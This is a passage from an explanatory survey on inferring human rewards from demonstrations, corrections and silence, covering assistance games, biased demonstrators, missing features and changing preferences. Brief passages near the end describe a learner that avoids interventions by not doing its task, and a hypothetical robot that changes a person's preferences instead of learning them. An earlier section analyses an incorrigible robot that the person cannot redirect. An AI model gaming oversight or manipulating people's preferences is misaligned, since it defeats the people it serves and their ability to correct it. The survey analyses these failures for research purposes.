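In random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, this method chose an average of 17 single-action demonstrations, and a learner that saw them took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped too soon, after five to eight demonstrations, and its learner took a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. It also took between nine minutes and almost three hours per grid, while the newer method took one second.

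The same calculation shows how much a learner loses by choosing queries without knowing the true reward. In 100 random 10 × 10 grids, Brown and Niekum compared several active IRL rules with their teacher's sequence. Queries based on value at risk did nearly as well as the teacher's choices, while entropy queries did no better than random ones. The benchmark is approximate, because the teacher chooses greedily and may not find the smallest set. But the results suggest that, in small grids, a learner with a good rule for choosing queries would gain little from a knowledgeable teacher.

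A learner can get more out of the same examples if it knows that a teacher picked them. Suppose the robot and the person agree that the person will always demonstrate the delivery on which they are almost indifferent. The robot can then infer θ from one walk round the lawn with 11.5 minutes to save. But if the person was only delivering a parcel rather than teaching, with 8 minutes to save, the robot would wrongly conclude that θ is 8.

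Brown and Niekum build a softer version of this inference into Bayesian IRL. They multiply the usual probability of the demonstrations by exp(−λ · gap), where the gap is how much less informative the demonstrations are under a candidate reward than the best demonstrations for that reward would have been. If λ is zero, the learner assumes no teaching, and as λ grows, it relies more on the teacher's skill. In a ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The teacher was the algorithm above, so the experiment shows what a learner can gain from ideal teaching but doesn't test teaching by ordinary people.

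### Why a person would want to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why people might depart from what would be best if they were acting alone in order to teach a robot. In their cooperative game, a person and a robot share an environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person can see. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward without adopting the person's desires, so if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee but not want any itself. Because the robot's later actions affect the shared reward, the person gains by teaching it about the hidden parameter.

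Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the person should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that takes this as an expert demonstration infers only that staples are worth more, by some unknown amount, and makes 90 of them.

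| The person makes | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Staples are better | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| One of each | Both are equally good | 50 of each | 1.00 + 50 = 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The same reasoning applies whenever the better item is worth less than 51/92, or about 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert demonstrations.

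They tested the idea in a simulated grid where the robot used a standard IRL method. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator balanced its own reward against how closely its route's features matched those the robot would expect from the true reward, so it visited several good areas. Across 500 random rewards, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than the expert ones, with both three and ten features. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. If it expected none, many different rewards led to the same predicted route, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which of them was correct.

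In theory, the person and the robot could calculate the best pair of strategies for the game together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, and that the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about the reward. Such problems are still hard to solve, and the result assumes that the two agree on their strategies beforehand. Amin and colleagues point out that the game covers only one task, so teaching does not remove the ambiguity left by a single environment. They suggest combining the game with their own sequence of tasks.

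### What a robot misses if it thinks the person acts alone

A person and a robot can fail to coordinate even in a tiny game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth, each either at the side or on top. An L needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order, while the other shape needs both at the side.

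Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. The person places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person acts alone reasons that someone who wanted the L would have done this half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape always. The probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 · ½) = 1/3,

so the robot still bets on the L and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the L. Whatever the person does, the robot builds the wrong shape. This happens whenever the initial probability is below one third, and a more careful person cannot prevent it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible, since the person has no way to redirect it.

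A robot that expects the person to teach can tell which shape they want. Someone who wanted the L would do better to start on top, because that move fits only the L. A block at the side therefore signals the other shape, and the robot places the last block beside it. Starting on top doesn't reduce the reward, since both moves are equally good for building the L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result in every game where each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. Checking whether a game meets these conditions takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of human actions and the number of robot actions.

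This reasoning works only if the person imagines a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Under the paper's formulas, with moderate randomness, the imagined robot would finish the L 88% of the time after a block on top and 66% after one at the side, so a person who wants the L should start on top. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, it would finish the L either way, and the first block would no longer indicate which shape the person wants. If someone who wants the L casually starts at the side, the teaching-aware robot confidently builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is still easier to steer than one that ignores half the person's options, but they tested this by calculation and not with people.

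### Assistance with more than a handful of goals

Researchers now usually call this framework an assistance game. Most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

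A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because almost every block it tried at first was wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the rest of the house and the person's next moves, then searching through possible plans based on those predictions. It trained with a simulated builder that combined planning with imitation of five real people. On houses it hadn't seen, the assistant built about a quarter of the structure and cut the simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% of the structure.

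Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. It also seemed to learn from corrections, although nobody had programmed a rule for them. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. In an assistance game, a correction is evidence about the player's plan, as any other action is, because it is more likely under some plans than others.

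Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant learns the best response to a fixed model of how people build instead of relying on the player to teach it, so its success depends on that model. They propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask a clarifying question before answering, but their paper does not test the proposal.

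The incentive to teach honestly also depends on the robot serving only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people choose among options and then maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person may gain by misleading the robot about what they like. But to mislead it, they must choose an option that is worse for themselves, so the temptation shrinks as that choice makes them give up more reward.

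## What goes wrong when the person errs or the learner's model is too narrow?

A learner that models a person incorrectly can become certain of the wrong reward function, and more data may only make it more certain. Most of the methods so far assume that people choose well apart from random errors, that the learner has a feature for everything people care about, and that a person's reward function never changes. Some also assume that silence means approval.

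### Errors with a pattern

The Boltzmann model covers only random mistakes, but people also err in consistent ways. Suppose the person overestimates the time the shortcut saves by 50% when they are tired. Crossing the lawn would save 8 minutes on every delivery, and θ is 11.5. The person goes round on rested days and crosses on tired ones, when the saving looks like 12 minutes.

A robot that knows about this error, and can tell on which days the person is tired, learns that θ is between 8 and 12, whereas perfect choices would have shown only that θ is at least 8. If the person is tired half the time, a robot that attributes the variation to random errors wrongly settles on 8 as its best estimate of θ, and becomes more confident in it with each delivery.

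Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that a person's errors can make the learner's reward estimates better or worse. They altered one part at a time of the standard calculation for finding an optimal policy, which gave eight kinds of error. Some simulated people chose partly at random, some ignored rewards more than a few steps away, and others overestimated their luck or their control over chance events. At first, the researchers always told the learner which kind of error the person made. In 20 random problems with 64 candidate rewards each, seven of the eight errors could, at the right strength, lead to better estimates after 30 observed actions than perfect behaviour did. The exception combined loss aversion with reduced sensitivity to large amounts. Many of the more extreme errors made the estimates worse.

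Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Log loss in the table is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that gives all four equal probability has a log loss of 1.386. The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single estimate of the weights.

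| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward | Similarity to the true weights (1 is best) | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Short-sighted drivers who valued speed highly left the road to overtake, while those who valued it less merged. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged whatever their reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about that reward.

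Learning from a person's behaviour can do harm when the learner has the wrong model of their errors. When the learner assumed Boltzmann errors regardless of the real ones, its estimates could be worse than its starting beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The learner concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

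The learner's model of the person's errors need not be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. So did a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. Building such a model for real people is harder, because they combine several biases and nobody can look up their true reward to check the result. Chan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from data brought very limited benefit.

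Varied tasks can at least reveal that a model is wrong. The person who is tired half the time would also cross half the time to save 11 minutes, whereas the Boltzmann model with θ = 8 and β = 1 predicts that they would cross 95% of the time. The regret bounds for people who choose badly can't reveal such an error, because they measure the learner against the person's actual choices, biases included.

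### When the robot lacks a feature

Suppose the shortcut also passes a baby's window, and the person doesn't want to wake the baby. The robot has features only for minutes and wheel tracks. On Monday, the baby is asleep and the person goes round, although crossing would save 14 minutes. On Tuesday, the baby is awake and the person crosses to save 12 minutes. No single θ fits both choices. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model with a fixed β settles on θ = 13, so it would have crossed on Monday and gone round on Tuesday, the opposite of what the person did.

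In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β along with the weights. If no weights make the person's behaviour look sensible, the most probable β is low. At a low β, all behaviour is about equally likely under every reward, so the robot's beliefs about the weights hardly change. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues keep the length of the weight vector fixed.

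They tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup across a table and had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights and a high β. When people kept the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every set of weights. But when these demonstrations started from a different position, some of the routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong reason.

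A feature can also differ from what people have in mind. The robot's height feature added up the cup's height along the whole route, so the best route by that measure lowered the cup to the table at once. Most people lowered it gradually. One such demonstration wasn't enough to identify the right feature with confidence, but all 12 demonstrations together pointed to it.

Tracking every combination of weights and β takes too long during a push, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the push alone:

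β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²)).

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and only the downward part of a push affects it. If someone pushes with a force of 6 downwards and 8 sideways, |u|² is 100 and |u\*|² is 36. The difference of 64 is effort that changes in height don't explain. If the force is 9.8 downwards and 2 sideways, the difference is 4, and β is 16 times as high.

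The robot converts β into a probability q that its features explain the correction, using labelled corrections from 12 other people. It then makes a smaller update than usual:

new w = w + ηq(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)).

With q = 1 this is the update of Bajcsy and colleagues, and with q = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

In a further study, 12 people corrected an arm that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Regret was significantly lower with the cautious update when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but not significantly different when it had the feature. With the cautious update, participants reported fewer unwanted side effects of their corrections, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. This makes sense, since a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't do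 what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues suggest the robot could stop and ask for clarification.

Adding more features doesn't remove the problem. The more features a robot has, the more likely some combination fits a correction made for another reason. If the baby were asleep during every delivery, a high enough θ would explain all the person's choices, and the robot would have no evidence against it.

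### When the person neglects a feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations reveal little about it. Someone guiding an arm with a full coffee cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had no attention to spare. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving each feature its own reliability:

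P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(route)), summed over all features i.

The probability depends only on the product βᵢwᵢ, so a person who cares a lot about the laptop but pays little attention to it looks the same as an attentive person who cares only a little. The method tries to tell these two people apart by asking questions.

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not pursue that feature, leaving out features that a language model judges irrelevant.
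3. Name the features that the person probably neglected, and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
4. Fit the weights to all the demonstrations. For the neglected features, use a high βᵢ in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old. Do the reverse for the other features.

The method can't discover a feature missing from the robot's list. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, it generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

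Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm. The robot asked for new demonstrations without guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the neglected feature. They scored each learned reward by the routes the robot would choose under it, on a scale from the worst test route to the best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot had only shown its behaviour.

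Most of this difference came from the weighting in step 4, which Merker and colleagues had used only when the robot named the feature. Without it, the score after an explanation also fell, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were not significant. An explanation may therefore help mainly because the robot can then treat the new demonstrations as being about the feature it named. The robot always named the right feature, so the user study did not test whether the method can find it.

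### A mistake that nobody notices

Suppose the lawn robot again crosses to save 9 minutes when θ is 11.5, but this time the person is indoors and says nothing. A robot that treats silence as approval infers that θ is at most 9, which permanently rules out the true value. Allowing for losses of up to a minute would raise the limit only to 10.

The ellipsoid algorithm for repeated IRL avoids this error because it changes its estimate only after a demonstration, so an unnoticed mistake never removes θ\*. The mistake still affects the person, and the robot may repeat it. If the person notices each mistake with probability q, the limit on the expected number of mistakes is the original limit divided by q. On the lawn, where there can be at most three noticed mistakes, someone who notices a quarter of all mistakes may experience up to 12 on average.

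A learner could also treat silence as weak evidence. Suppose the person watches half of the deliveries and objects to any loss of more than a minute that they see. If every θ from 0 to 16 is equally likely, the probability that θ is above 10 starts at 37.5%, and one silent crossing at 9 minutes lowers it to 23%. But the robot needs a realistic estimate of how often the person watches. If it assumed the person watched 90% of deliveries, three silent crossings would lower the probability to 0.06%. A person who watches only half would miss all three crossings one time in eight, and so stay silent even if each one lost more than a minute.

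### The options that the person passed over

Jeon and colleagues treat silence as a choice. Their framework, reward-rational choice, applies the Boltzmann formula to whatever options the person had. The framework also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores only behaviour.

A demonstration already shows the robot a route, but the robot has to translate other kinds of feedback into routes. It interprets a push as a choice of the bent path it computes from that push, and an instruction to avoid the rug as a choice of any route that keeps off it. If the person switches the robot off, the chosen behavior is to stay put from then on. If the person does nothing, it is to follow the rest of the planned route. Even an untouched carpet is evidence of what the residents want, since they could have walked on it.

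The meaning of silence then depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose a delivery by the path is worth 30 minutes to the person, and the robot crosses to save 9 minutes and hears nothing from the person. If the person never errs, the robot can draw the following conclusions.

| What the person could have done | What silence implies |
|---|---|
| Sent the robot round at no effort | θ ≤ 9 |
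| Sent the robot round, with effort as bad as a 3-minute delay | θ ≤ 12 |
| Only stopped the robot, which would lose the delivery | θ ≤ 39, which the robot already knew |
| Nothing, because they weren't watching | Nothing |

A learner that assumes the first row when another one applies may rule out the true θ.

Using one formula for all feedback also lets a learner combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, or choose which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that in simulated grids, demonstrations were most informative at first, while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

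Multiplying the probabilities treats each piece of feedback as separate evidence, which ignores what the robot could learn from the type of feedback a person chooses to give. In one simulated example, a person could either push a robot onto another path or switch it off, and every available push led through lava. A person who switched the robot off had therefore rejected the pushes, which gave the robot more evidence about lava than the switch alone would have. But if the person chose between pushing and switching off at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice had high regret. If the choice was at least moderately deliberate, misjudging how deliberate it was did little harm to the robot's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that dropping the assumption is safer for people who are poor at choosing the type of feedback.

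### Why people stay silent

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks to study what makes people step in. They used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was compared with the best one available. These estimates were nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. The robot's recent progress was a better predictor, because people tended to take over after it had stalled or regressed. A person may therefore not step in after one bad action if the attempt is otherwise going well.

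Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in when the robot has made too little progress over the last few moments. They used it to compare six learning algorithms, and the ranking exactly matched the one obtained with real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions gave a less accurate ranking.

*MILE* (2025) points out that earlier methods used people's decisions not to intervene without modelling the reasons for them. *MILE* also models what the person expects the robot to do, since a person may stay silent only because they expect it to recover. Approval may even be falling during the silence just before a correction, as in the steady decline that Wang and Fitzgerald assume.

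A learner that tries to avoid interventions may succeed without doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two learners in a simulated spacecraft landing, with fixed rules in place of a human supervisor. Both learned to avoid interventions, one by landing and the other by staying away from the ground.

*Parenting* (2019) proposes the simplest safeguard, which is to learn nothing from behaviour that nobody saw. In its test, a learner received a penalty for taking a shortcut, but only while a supervisor was present. The learner trained with the supervisor present, and its policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor left. In the other four, the change in its surroundings made it run into a wall.

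Ignoring all silence would waste information, though. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, some trainers deliberately say nothing to show that an action was right, and others to show that it was wrong. A learner that works out which one a trainer means can learn significantly faster.

### When the reward changes

Suppose that θ can change by up to 0.1 minutes between deliveries, as the grass grows or the person's priorities shift. To be sure its range still contains the true value, the robot has to widen the range by 0.1 minutes at each end after every delivery. If it asks about the midpoint once every five deliveries, the range eventually cycles, shrinking from 2 minutes to 1 after each question and growing back to 2 before the next. The estimate stays within a minute of θ, but the robot has to keep asking indefinitely.

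A robot that has narrowed its range for θ to between 11 and 12, and never widens it, can't recover if θ then falls to 5. A learner that takes small gradient steps can still move towards 5, but it needs new corrections. When the learner doesn't choose its tasks, the number of mistakes also no longer has a fixed limit, since every change in θ can cause new ones.

Questions can also affect the evidence. When Merker and colleagues' robot named one feature, people's demonstrations varied more in the other features, apparently because they paid less attention to them. The participants still had the same four goals, so a robot would have been wrong to interpret this variation as indifference. The low βᵢ for the other features in step 4 guards against this mistake.

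A question might also change the person's preference. If the robot asks how bad wheel tracks are, the person may start to notice them, and θ may rise from 11.5 to 14. The person's choices before and after the question are both sincere. The robot can learn from more data that θ has changed, but not whether it should act on the old value or the new one.

The robot's actions could have the same kind of influence. If it crossed the lawn every day until the person stopped minding the tracks, θ would fall and the objections would end. Judged by the person's current reward, the robot would from then on make no mistakes and have no regret, but it would have changed the person's preference instead of learning it.
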